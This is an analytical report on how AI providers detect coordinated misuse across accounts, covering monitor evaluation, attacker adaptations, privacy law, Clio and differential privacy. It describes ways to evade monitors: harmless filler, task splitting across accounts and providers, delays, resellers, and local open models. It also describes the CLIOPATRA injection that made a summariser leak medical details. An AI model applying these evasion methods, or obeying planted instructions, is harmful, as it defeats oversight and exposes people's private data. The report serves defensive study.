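Independent reviewers could estimate the rate of wrongful bans by checking a random sample of all bans. If they checked 300 and found no mistakes, the true error rate would probably be below 1 percent. The share of appeals that succeed is a poor substitute, since many innocent people never appeal.

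### How to test a provider's system

An evaluator could begin by planting campaigns, with the provider's permission. The evaluator would open accounts and use them for harmless tasks that the provider has agreed to treat as forbidden, without telling the detection staff which accounts are involved. The campaigns should vary in how many traces their accounts share, because a campaign whose accounts all use one payment card tests little except the payment check. The evaluator should also plant innocent groups, such as 30 people working on the same assignment, and record what happens to them.

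The test needs many campaigns to estimate recall precisely. If a monitor catches 33 of 50 campaigns, its measured recall is 66 percent, but the true figure could easily be anywhere from 52 to 78 percent. Brown and colleagues ran 50 attack tasks five times, with fresh harmless traffic each time. Repeating the runs shows how much the harmless traffic affects the results, but it can't replace testing a wider range of attacks.

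The sample of harmless traffic needs to be large as well as realistic. If the false-positive rate were just low enough for half the flags to be correct in the first example, the 27,200 harmless conversations in Brown and colleagues' larger simulation would produce only about two false flags. Showing with reasonable confidence that the rate is that low would take about 45,000 harmless conversations, even if none were flagged. The best test runs the monitor on the provider's live traffic, where the mixture of customers is real, and has investigators check a sample of the flags. The evaluator can then calculate precision for several assumed rates of misuse, such as one conversation in 1,000, one in 10,000 and one in 100,000.

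Precision measured at one service may not apply to another. When companies tried OpenAI's new classifier for images of child sexual abuse, reviewers at one company confirmed 72 percent of its high-confidence flags, according to Newsroom America. At another, a quarter of flagged cases led to a ban. The two measures differ, but they suggest that each company should check its own flags before deciding how to act on them.

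The evaluator should set the thresholds before seeing the test data, then test the monitor on tasks and tools it has never encountered. In experiments by Abbasi and colleagues, one detector reached an AUC of 0.996 when trained and tested on the same benchmark, but none of the detectors trained on another benchmark did better than chance on that one. When fewer than about half of the tool calls used familiar tools, the ranking of some detectors reversed. For split misuse, the evaluator should also have different people and models divide the tasks, since a monitor might learn one model's way of dividing work.

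To measure speed, the evaluator should record when the monitor first flags each planted campaign, when the provider acts, and what the operator has obtained by then. The most useful summary is the share of all planted campaigns that the provider stops before the operator achieves the harmful goal, because an average delay among detected campaigns would leave out those the monitor missed.

Finally, the evaluator should report results separately for each type of campaign. Suppose a test contains 90 repeated-request campaigns and 10 divided-task campaigns, and the monitor catches 81 of the first and 2 of the second. Its overall recall is 83 percent, but it misses eight of the 10 divided-task campaigns. Error rates can also differ between groups of people. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, note that OpenAI's image classifier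 caught 61.3 percent of abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 percent for the other racial groups reported. They could see this gap only because OpenAI had published the breakdown. The evaluator should also compare the monitor's false-positive rates by language, country and profession, and check in particular how often it flags security researchers and people who connect through shared networks.

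## How attackers adapt and which signals survive

A monitor that does well in a test may do worse once attackers learn how it works, because they can change the behavior it measures. Each change weakens some signals but leaves others intact, and most changes make the attacker's work slower or more expensive.

| Adaptation | What it weakens | What remains | Cost to the operator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
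| Adding harmless requests | The share of activity that looks suspicious | The suspicious requests and their total number | Paying for the extra requests |
| Rewording | Matches between texts and, in part, between meanings | Targets, files, payments, network addresses | Very little with a language model |
| Waiting between requests | Bursts and hand-offs | Everything except timing | Slower work |
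| More accounts with fewer requests each | The history of each account | Links between accounts | More accounts to obtain and keep separate |
| Buying access from a reseller | Identity, origin and normal patterns of use | The text of the prompts | A fee, and a stranger who may read everything |
| Using several providers | The campaign's apparent size, and links between accounts at different companies | Each provider's own part | Uneven quality and more software to maintain |
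| Running the revealing parts on a local model | Suspicious content | The harmless parts and any traces they carry | Hardware, and usually a weaker model |

The number of harmless requests an attacker must add also depends on the kind of campaign. If the operators behind the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report had sent nine harmless requests with each real one, they would have needed 144 million extra requests. At the same ratio, someone with a task split into six requests would need only 54 extra.

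Delay, too, helps some attackers more than others. A provider that has to search a day's traffic for the next piece of a task, instead of five seconds' worth, has about 17,000 times as many requests to consider. Waiting a day between pieces adds only five days to a six-piece task, but a distiller who waited that long between requests would get one answer per account per day. An intruder may not be able to wait either, since the target could change a stolen password in the meantime.

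An operator who spreads work thinly across more accounts to hide each one's history also has many more chances to link two of them by mistake, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of accounts. Six accounts form 15 pairs, and 60 form 1,770. If each pair had a 0.1 percent chance of accidentally sharing a rare trace, the expected number of such links would rise from 0.015 to about 1.8.

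### Camouflage and fake followers

Harmless filler is an old problem in the detection of fake followers and reviews, where researchers call it camouflage. Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, designed a score that camouflage cannot lower. They start with a graph that has accounts on one side and the people or products they follow or review on the other. For any set S drawn from both sides, the score is

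g(S) = (total weight of the links inside S) / (number of members of S).

A link to an item with d links is weighted 1 / log(d + 5), so links to popular items count for less. The algorithm starts with the whole graph and repeatedly removes the node that contributes least to the score. It then returns the highest-scoring set it found along the way, which always has at least half the best possible score.

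Suppose 50 fake accounts all follow the same 50 paying customers. That makes 2,500 links among 100 members, so the score is 25 if we ignore the weights. If each fake account also follows 500 celebrities, the score stays at 25 because the new links lead outside the set. But the cosine similarity between two fake accounts would fall from 1 to about 0.09 if they followed different celebrities.

The fraudsters can still avoid detection by posting fewer fake reviews. Hooi and colleagues calculated that, in data from TripAdvisor, 50 fake accounts promoting 100 products would have to write fewer than 2 percent of the possible reviews to stay hidden, or fewer than two per account on average. The calculation assumes that at least half of each product's reviews are fake, since otherwise whoever paid for them would gain little.

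In a Twitter graph of 41.7 million accounts, Fraudar found 4,031 followers that had made 68 percent of all possible links to a set of 4,313 accounts. The researchers inspected samples without knowing which accounts the algorithm had picked. They labelled 57 percent of the detected followers as fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 25 percent of accounts with similar follower counts and 12 percent of random accounts. The labels are rough because people delete honest accounts too, but 41 percent of the detected followers had also advertised services that sell followers.

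Fraudar works because fraudsters who sell fake follows cannot avoid creating them. A distiller who needs the same kind of answer thousands of times is similarly constrained, but someone who splits a task across accounts is not, because no two accounts have to request the same thing. Hooi and colleagues also point out that Fraudar is unlikely to find a fraudulent group much less dense than the densest normal ones. An AI provider has very dense normal groups, such as the users of a popular app, which may help explain why Khilar found that Fraudar caught at most 1 percent of simulated copying campaigns.

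### Accounts run by language models

Camouflage adds activity but leaves the evidence in place, while rewording changes the evidence itself. Language models let one operator give each account its own vocabulary and working hours with almost no effort.

Tests of coordination networks provide little evidence about operators who use language models to avoid detection, because most of the labelled accounts come from operations that Twitter removed before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Those earlier operators had to pay people to vary the wording or accept repetition. A detector's AUC on their accounts is probably an upper limit on its AUC against operators who use language models.

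Real operators don't always disguise the links between their accounts. Those running the 68 TikTok accounts that Luceri and colleagues found in 2024 could have used language models to vary the names and captions, but they left obvious similarities in place.

In the best measurement so far on requests to an AI model, Liao and colleagues found that a standard embedding model still detected about three quarters as many matching pieces after another model had rewritten them. Most of the signal probably survived because a rewritten question still has to get the same answer. However, the rewriting model wasn't trying to defeat the embedding, so a deliberate attempt might remove more of the signal. Rewording also doesn't change anything the operator needs to state exactly, such as a server's address or the contents of a file.

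### What happened with image classifiers

Researchers who protect image classifiers have already been through several rounds of attack and defence. The attacker tries to make the classifier mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Without access to the model's internals, the attacker has to submit many near-copies and see how the answers change. Stateful defences store the images they receive, and reject a new image or ban the account if the image is too similar to a stored one. A leading example, Blacklight, stopped every standard attack that its designers tried.

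Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, then defeated Blacklight and three similar defences. They adapted six known attacks, and on each dataset at least one of these succeeded against each defence in 99 percent or more of attempts. The extra queries would have cost between $1 and $18. Each rejection helped the attacker by revealing something about how similar two images could be without being rejected.

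Ordinary attacks, without adaptation, beat the defence that kept a separate record for each account and banned offenders. They succeeded with fewer than 25 accounts, and in one case with two. Blacklight compares each image with those from all accounts, so opening more accounts gives no advantage. This is a good argument for pooling records across accounts, even though Blacklight failed for other reasons.

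A defender can respond by lowering the similarity needed to reject an image, but this can also block innocent users, who send similar images too. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) analyses this trade-off mathematically and derives upper limits on the detection rate for a broad class of these defences.

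Later defences did much better by using additional evidence. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) argues that an attacker can disguise single queries but cannot hide the features of the whole sequence. *AdvQDet* (2024) trained an embedding model to recognise altered copies. Against six attacks adapted with Feng and colleagues' method, it needed about three queries on average to detect an attack, and none succeeded.

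Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, add a test of how each query depends on earlier answers. An attacker chooses queries based on the classifier's earlier answers, which leaves a pattern over time in the classifier's confidence scores. Successive frames from a security camera also look alike, but they don't depend on those answers. Because the new test removes false alarms, the similarity test can use a looser standard. The system detected up to 100 percent of attack sequences and wrongly flagged at most 6 percent of harmless ones, compared with 42 percent for an earlier defence. It also withstood Feng and colleagues' attack.

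Most of these results test a new defence against an attack designed to beat older ones, so the improvement may not last. They are also only loosely comparable to language model misuse, because an image attacker needs near-identical queries, often thousands of them, while a divided task may need only six requests that are all different.

Two lessons probably carry over. An operator who rewords a refused request and tries again is reacting to the model's answer, and a provider could look for that reaction within and across accounts. Visible refusals and bans also show the operator what the provider can detect. The people who attacked Brown and colleagues' monitor had even better feedback because they could see its scores.

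A provider could reveal less by responding covertly. In a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. But the agencies report that distillers already check the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures. A customer whom the provider wrongly suspected would also get worse answers, and wouldn't know to appeal.

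### How hard it is to search a large graph

Even when a campaign leaves links between its accounts, finding the group can take an infeasible amount of computing. Mathematicians study this difficulty through the planted-clique problem. Someone starts with a million accounts and tosses a coin for each pair to decide whether to link them. They then secretly choose k accounts and link every pair among them, forming a clique. The analyst must find the clique from the finished graph alone.

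In principle, a clique of 40 is large enough to find. The expected number of cliques of size k that arise by chance is

C(n, k) × 2^(−k(k − 1)/2),

where n is the number of accounts and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. With a million accounts, this gives about 130 cliques of 33 accounts but only 0.0004 of 34. A clique of 40 is therefore almost certainly the planted one. The trouble is that a million accounts contain about 10¹⁹² possible groups of 40, far too many to check.

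Known efficient methods need a clique of roughly √n accounts, or about 1,000, because a much smaller clique barely changes how many links each member has. Coin tosses give an account about 500,000 links, with a typical variation of about 500. Belonging to a clique of 40 adds only about 20 links, which is too few to stand out. A clique of 1,000 adds about 500, as much as the typical variation, and a method that combines this evidence from the whole graph can pick out the group. Many computer scientists suspect that no efficient method can do much better.

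Unlike this graph, a provider's graph would not link half of all pairs of accounts. If the provider uses only rare traces, an account might have two false links on average instead of 500,000. Random links would then produce about one clique of three accounts in the whole graph, and almost never one of four. The search is also quick, because the analyst only has to check each account's few neighbours. Rare traces therefore strengthen the evidence about each pair of accounts and can also make an otherwise hopeless search easy.

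In practice, false links between accounts are not random. Ten colleagues who share a company card form a clique of ten, so a provider will find many innocent cliques. The difficulty is then judging which cliques are malicious, and more computing power alone won't solve that.

In the planted-clique problem, every pair in the hidden group is linked, which also gives the analyst an advantage that a divided task may not. Six accounts that share a task might form only a chain, in which the first shares a file with the second, the second shares a target with the third, and so on. With two random links per account, about 16 million chains of six accounts would arise by chance. The analyst could easily find the real chain but could not tell it from the others by its shape.

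If the provider already knows that one account is malicious, it has far fewer chains to check. Only about 32 chance chains of six begin at that account, and an investigator could read them all. Evidence that exposes a single account, such as one careless request, may therefore be more useful than a better algorithm for searching the graph.

### Resellers and several providers

Some operators don't open their own accounts but use transfer stations, businesses that resell access to American AI models without permission, often to customers in China, where the providers don't offer it. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, divides a provider's evidence into prompts, identity, network origin and behaviour over time. A transfer station can weaken all of these except the prompts. It replaces the customer's identity with purchased credentials and sends traffic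 through rented servers, which it changes faster than providers can block them. It also mixes the distiller's requests with other people's coding and translation work.

This mixing spares the distiller the main expense of camouflage, because other customers are paying for the harmless filler. How well it works depends on what the provider measures. Suppose a distiller's template makes up 2 percent of a station's requests. A monitor that averages suspicion over each account will barely register the template, but one that counts it across all accounts will get the same number however many other customers the station has. Fraudar's score is similarly unaffected by links to celebrities. The station cannot hide the prompts from the provider, because the model must receive them to answer.

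Bans also have less effect on a business that expects them. CNAS found a transfer station that lists "ban cost" among its standard operating expenses. At a hypothetical $20 per replacement account, banning each account after 1,000 requests would add two cents to the cost of a request, and banning it after 100 would add 20 cents. How quickly a provider bans accounts may therefore matter more than how many it bans.

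Resellers make more money when they use each subscription fully, so heavy use is also a signal. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to look for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use. A reseller could hide by leaving much of each subscription idle, but would then have to buy more subscriptions to serve the same customers. Some honest programmers also use their full allowance, so heavy use is a better reason to look for other evidence than to ban an account.

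When an attacker uses several providers, no single company can link the accounts at one provider to those at another. If a distiller has 300 accounts at one provider, that provider can compare 44,850 pairs. If the distiller has 100 accounts at each of three providers, each provider can compare only 4,950 pairs, or 14,850 in total. If a task is split into six pieces across two accounts at each of three providers, only three of the 15 pairs can be compared. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, Chinese distillers deliberately spread their work in this way, and their software switches to another route when a provider blocks one. They may lose little by doing so, since they want to copy the best abilities of each model anyway.

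Legitimate routing services, which CNAS calls token mixers, can unintentionally have the same effect. They let a programmer reach many models through one connection, and may send each request to the cheapest or best model for it. The provider may see only the router's credentials, while the routing company can see which customer sent the request. Some users run the routing software themselves, so no outside company has the combined record of their requests. Sharing signals between companies could restore some of the missing links between requests, and stricter identity checks could make accounts more expensive to replace.

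### When the operator doesn't need a provider

Attackers can avoid a provider's monitor most completely by using a model that runs elsewhere. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so its developer cannot monitor how people use it or ban them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, adds that people with the weights can often easily reverse the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

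How much work attackers can move away from monitored providers depends on how good open models are. In October 2026, Lee and Barry estimated the gap between open and closed models for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using an index that combines results from cybersecurity tests. The best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The leading closed models scored 171. Some scores rest on only a few tests, so the gap in months is approximate.

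As a rough rule, attackers no longer need a monitored provider for hacking tasks that the best closed models could do by March 2026. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*. When Firefox's developers publish a security fix, some time passes before users receive it. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each.

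The espionage campaign of September 2025 would probably fall into this category too. AISI tested the earlier GLM-5.2 on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released two months after it noticed the espionage. The simulation had no defenders, so the result doesn't prove that GLM-5.2 could break into a well-protected bank. But the result suggests that a group with the same plan could now do much of the work on its own machines.

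Safeguards built into the open models seem to offer little protection. In simulated tests, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time with simple techniques (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). They work for Anthropic, which sells competing models, but other evidence also suggests that open models' safeguards are weak. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. Attackers already use open models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Dream found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

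Cost is unlikely to deter many operators. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long attempt at its simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with Opus 4.5. But running a large model privately requires expensive hardware, and an operator who rents it leaves payment records with another company.

An operator who still needs a closed model for the hardest parts of a task can send it only those parts, as Jones and colleagues showed. A payment card or a target's address could still link the accounts, but the provider would never see the revealing requests.

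Monitoring therefore protects against misuse of a dangerous new ability only until open models catch up, which may take half a year in cybersecurity and less elsewhere. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open model was 93 days behind on general ability in early December. Defenders can use the delay to fix weaknesses before open models can exploit them.

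Distillers who want to copy the newest closed model can't switch to open models as hackers can, because they have to send the closed model many requests, directly or through a reseller. As open models improve, hackers may move their divided tasks to computers that no provider monitors, and the campaigns providers still see may increasingly be distillation campaigns with repeated requests. A fall in detected hacking would then be poor evidence that monitoring had deterred anyone.

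## What privacy rules and privacy technology allow

Providers also sometimes cannot see activity on their own services. A contract may forbid a provider from storing what a customer writes, and some services encrypt requests so that nobody at the company can read them. How much these limits harm detection depends on the data each step needs. The periods in the table are estimates based on how the methods work.

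| Detection step | Data it needs | For how long | Does it link people? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scoring a request or session | The text of the current session | Until the session ends | No |
| Judging one account's history | Its most suspicious excerpts, or a checklist of what it has obtained | Weeks or months | Only one customer's own sessions |
| Matching traces | Cards, network addresses, file fingerprints and similar records | As long as a campaign lasts | Yes |
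| Testing timing | Start and end times of each account's requests | Hours to weeks | Yes |
| Grouping requests by meaning | Embeddings and suspicious excerpts from all accounts | As long as the gaps between pieces | Yes, including strangers with similar interests |
| Investigating a cluster | Full conversations and account records | Until any appeal ends | Yes, and it may name a suspect |

A provider can score a session and then delete the text, and it can compare payment cards or request times without keeping any text. Grouping requests by meaning is more intrusive because it uses content from many people at once. Brown and colleagues' monitor keeps only excerpts from suspicious requests and an average embedding for each cluster, while TwinGate has to keep an embedding of every request. Embeddings aren't anonymous, because software can often reconstruct a short text from its embedding, as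 John Morris and colleagues showed in 2023.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic keep

By default, OpenAI keeps API usage logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse. The logs may include prompts and answers, and OpenAI can keep them longer if the law requires it or it needs them to prevent harm. Approved business customers can choose zero data retention, under which a provider does not store their prompts and answers after processing. This option never covered consumer plans such as ChatGPT Free and Plus, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

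Even for zero-retention customers, OpenAI keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material. Anthropic's exception is broader. If its automated systems flag a session, it may keep the prompts and answers for up to two years, according to its *API and data retention* page. Anthropic also keeps its safety classifiers' results for zero-retention customers. The retention period for these results was seven years according to an older page, *Data input controls and audit*, but may have changed.

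Text that looked harmful on its own is therefore the most likely to be kept. If Anthropic's classifiers flagged 3 percent of the pieces of split tasks, as the guard models in Kothamasu and colleagues' tests did, and flagged each piece independently, there would be about a 17 percent chance that any text from a six-piece task was kept. OpenAI classes account details, billing information and usage statistics as system data, separate from customer content, so it can probably still compare payment cards and request times even without the text.

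In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers from its strongest models for 30 days, even for customers with zero-retention agreements. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. One example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker tries hundreds of small rewordings of the same prompt, hoping that the model will answer at least one. Anthropic's staff cannot normally read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers may look at anything that automated systems flag. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. Anthropic has since extended the policy to newer models, most recently Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to its *Covered Models*.

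DeepLearning.AI reports in *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* that many businesses declined to use Fable 5 on these terms. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models with secret questions, refused to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have kept the questions.

Both companies then designed systems in which software analyses the content over time without their staff reading it. OpenAI previewed its system, Private Safety Processing, in August in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). When the software detects a problem, the customer receives a full alert, but OpenAI learns only the category and severity. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes Anthropic's system, which became public a day after OpenAI's post and sends flags to the customer's own staff for review. Anthropic is introducing the system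 in phases, and until it is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for their internal applications.

| Arrangement | Where prompts and answers are stored | Who or what can read them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, standard API | OpenAI's abuse logs, for up to 30 days | OpenAI's software and reviewers |
| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | Storage that the customer controls | The customer and OpenAI's software |
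| OpenAI, Private Retention | OpenAI's servers, encrypted | OpenAI's software, and staff only if the law requires it |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI's servers, if its classifiers flag the content | OpenAI's software and reviewers |
| Anthropic, zero retention | Nowhere, unless Anthropic's systems flag a session or the law requires storage | Approved reviewers, for flagged content |
| Anthropic, strongest models | Anthropic's or a cloud company's servers, for at least 30 days | Anthropic's software, and approved reviewers for flagged content |
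| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer's own cloud account, if it chooses | The customer and Anthropic's software |

OpenAI can move a zero-retention customer to Private Retention or Safety Retention for particular models by notifying the customer in writing. It reserves Safety Retention for cases where it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

A monitor that deletes everything after 30 days never has all six pieces of a task sent a week apart, because the first and last are 35 days apart. Cloud platforms divide the evidence further, because content sent to Claude through Amazon Bedrock stays in Amazon's environment. It is also unclear from the two announcements whether the software compares content from different customers, which it would have to do to find a task divided among accounts at several organisations.

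Sending flags to the customer makes sense if an intruder has stolen a bank's credentials, because the bank can cut off the intruder, but it makes less sense if the customer is running the campaign. Anthropic limits that risk by choosing which organisations are eligible and by continuing to run real-time classifiers on all traffic. However, those classifiers are weakest against tasks split into harmless pieces.

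### European data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, covers personal data, which means any information about an identifiable person. A prompt, a network address and a suspected link between two accounts can all qualify. Data is still covered if the provider replaces customers' names with codes but can match the codes back to customers. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing several provisions that matter for misuse detection, including the definition of personal data and the rule on automated decisions.

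A provider needs a legal basis for each use of personal data. For misuse detection, the most likely basis is legitimate interest, which has three conditions: the provider must be pursuing a lawful interest, its own or someone else's; it must need the data for that purpose; and the rights and interests of the people concerned must not outweigh the purpose. The regulation's preamble lists fraud prevention and network security as legitimate interests, and stopping an attack on a stranger's network seems to fit well. Necessity is harder to show, because a regulator could ask why the provider needs everyone's prompts if payment records would have caught the same campaigns.

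Data minimisation means that a provider may use only the data it needs. It may also keep that data only for as long as the purpose requires. The law sets no number of days, so a provider has to justify the retention period it chooses. These principles favour a monitor that stores excerpts from suspicious requests over one that stores everything.

Prompts also contain information about health, politics and religion, which has extra protection, so a company cannot process it on the basis of legitimate interest alone. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the restriction covers all of the data. It is not yet settled how far this limits security scans of chat logs.

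Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, including their behaviour, so a suspicion score for an individual's account probably counts. If the provider's legal basis for profiling is legitimate interest, people can object, and the provider must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue.

The rules are stricter when software alone makes a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Losing an API account could count as a significant effect for someone whose business depends on it, but perhaps not for a casual user.

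Adding a human reviewer may not be enough to avoid this rule. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By analogy, a cluster score might count as the decision if reviewers almost always approve bans based on it. Reviewers should therefore have the time and authority to disagree, which would also help prevent wrongful bans.

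Legal responsibility for linking accounts is also unclear. The law distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use data, from a processor, which acts on a controller's instructions. In OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2024), OpenAI agrees to act as its customers' processor and lists monitoring for platform abuse among the services it provides on their behalf. Checking one company's accounts for stolen credentials fits that description. Comparing two companies' prompts to protect a third fits less well, since neither customer may have wanted it. A regulator could treat OpenAI as a controller for that step, and OpenAI would then need a separate legal basis for it and have to give separate notice to the people affected. No court appears to have decided this question for AI accounts.

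### How Clio summarises conversations

Anthropic's Clio lets staff study how people use Claude without reading individual conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the usual process:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, for example by stating what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
2. An algorithm called k-means uses embeddings of the summaries to sort them into clusters of similar meaning.
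3. Clio discards clusters that contain too few conversations or too few different accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of summaries from each remaining cluster and writes a title and description, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any that could identify a person or small group.
6. Clio arranges the clusters into a hierarchy, from broad subjects to specific tasks, for analysts to explore.

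In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated auditor found private information in about 10 percent of the originals, 1.5 percent of the summaries and none of the final descriptions.

Small campaigns can be lost at the third step. If the minimum were 50 conversations, Clio would discard a cluster of six requests from six accounts. The six requests might instead fall in a large cluster on a common subject, where the description would probably not mention them. If that cluster had 1,000 conversations and the larger model read 50 of them, it would have about a 27 percent chance of reading at least one of the six, and one summary out of 50 would hardly affect the description. If the requests concern different subjects, they will also be in different clusters.

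When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it removes the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. Anthropic found three kinds of coordinated abuse this way. In one, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. In another, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt structure for sexual role-play. In the third, a set of accounts resold access to Claude. Some of the requests varied too much for a text-matching search to find, but Clio still grouped them by meaning.

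The first two were repeated-request campaigns, and a large amount of traffic revealed the third. These cases offer little evidence that Clio could find a divided task. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and that it may miss misuse spread over requests to different models. It also excludes accounts with zero-retention agreements. Anthropic does not automatically ban anyone based on a Clio cluster. Clio helped show why that would be unwise by revealing that Anthropic's classifiers were wrongly flagging several groups of security-related programming questions.

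Minimum cluster sizes protect privacy only if the accounts in a cluster belong to different people. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) exploited this weakness on a local copy of Clio. They planted conversations similar to a target's, so the target's conversation landed in a cluster made up mostly of planted ones. The planted text also contained instructions that led the summarising model to reveal the target's details. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the person's medical history in up to 65 percent of cases, and their answers were almost always right.

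The medical conversations were synthetic, and the success rate fell when Clio analysed more conversations. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let other researchers use Clio. An outside audit of the pilot failed to identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that the auditors did not consider this kind of attack. A provider that failed to detect coordinated accounts would therefore also protect privacy less well.

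### The limit set by differential privacy

Differential privacy is a stronger protection that mathematically guarantees a published result barely depends on any one person's data. Tamkin and colleagues write that it is hard to apply to Clio, a system for analysing AI conversations, because Clio produces detailed text. Annamalai and colleagues mention another such system, Urania, that provides formal guarantees.

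The guarantee concerns an analysis M that adds random noise to its result. Let D and D′ be two sets of records that differ only in one account's data. M protects each account at level ε if, for every set of possible results S,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

A smaller ε means stronger protection. If ε is 0.1, changing one account's data can make any result at most about 1.11 times as likely.

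The same guarantee limits how well anyone can detect a campaign from the published result. Let D contain a campaign of k accounts, and let D′ be the same records with those accounts behaving innocently. Changing the accounts one at a time multiplies the limit by e^ε at each step, or e^(kε) in all. If S is the set of results that would set off an alarm, then

detection rate ≤ e^(kε) × false-positive rate.

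The false-positive rate here is the share of datasets with no campaign in them that still set off the alarm. At a rate of 0.1 percent, the limits are as follows.

| Accounts in the campaign | Highest detection rate, ε = 0.1 | Highest detection rate, ε = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0.18% | 40% |
| 10 | 0.27% | No useful limit |
| 50 | 15% | No useful limit |
| 100 | No useful limit | No useful limit |

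For 100 accounts at ε = 0.1, the formula gives a figure above 100 percent, so it no longer constrains detection.

Suppose a provider publishes the number of accounts that mentioned a certain server, and an analyst knows what the number would normally be. To protect each account at ε = 0.1, the provider can add Laplace noise with a standard deviation of about 14. To keep false alarms at 0.1 percent, the analyst must ignore any rise below about 62. A campaign of ten accounts raises the true count by ten and sets off the alarm 0.27 percent of the time, which is the highest rate that ε = 0.1 allows for ten accounts. A campaign of 100 accounts sets it off about 99 percent of the time.

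The limit applies to any analyst, however clever, who has only the protected output. A provider that keeps its raw logs can search them for campaigns and publish protected statistics separately. Differential privacy would therefore prevent a provider from finding small campaigns only if the provider's own detectors were restricted to the protected output.

The limit also loosens with each new result. If the provider publishes ten results from the same accounts, each at ε = 0.1, the combined guarantee may weaken to ε = 1, and the limit for ten accounts disappears. The limit also loosens if the system protects each conversation instead of each account. At ε = 0.1 per conversation, ten accounts with ten conversations each count as 100 units, so the formula doesn't constrain detection even for a single result.

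### Services that the provider cannot read

Confidential computing goes further, because it can stop the provider from seeing the logs at all. It runs software in a part of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot inspect. Before sending a request, the user's device checks a signed statement from the hardware about which software is running. It then encrypts the request so that it can be decrypted only inside the protected area. The model processes the request there, and the software returns an encrypted answer and deletes both.

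Apple introduced a service of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024 for requests too demanding for its devices. It also hides the user's network address and uses credentials that confirm a device may use the service without revealing whose it is. If the operator cannot tell which requests come from the same account, it has no accounts to connect in a coordination network. Confer, a chatbot from Signal's co-founder Moxie Marlinspike, uses similar hardware to keep conversations private from the company that runs it.

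A provider can still monitor encrypted requests by running a monitor inside the protected area. The monitor could score each session and release only a warning. A stateful monitor could work the same way if the protected area kept an encrypted memory of earlier requests. Before sending anything, users could check which version of the monitor was running, if the provider published its code.

But a monitor that compares users has to store information about each of them, and each warning reveals something about the user who triggered it. In a related criticism of OpenAI's and Anthropic's new systems, DeepLearning.AI says that keeping data from employees is different from keeping it from the company's software. The software has to decrypt the data to scan it, wherever it is stored. In August DeepLearning.AI noted that neither company had published an independent audit of its design.

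### The dispute over monitoring across accounts

Linking accounts means analysing many innocent people to find a few guilty ones. Some innocent people keep separate accounts for good reasons. A journalist may separate work on a dangerous source from everything else, and an employee may want to ask about an illness without connecting the question to their job. A monitor that links those accounts removes a protection these people chose, even if no person reads the result.

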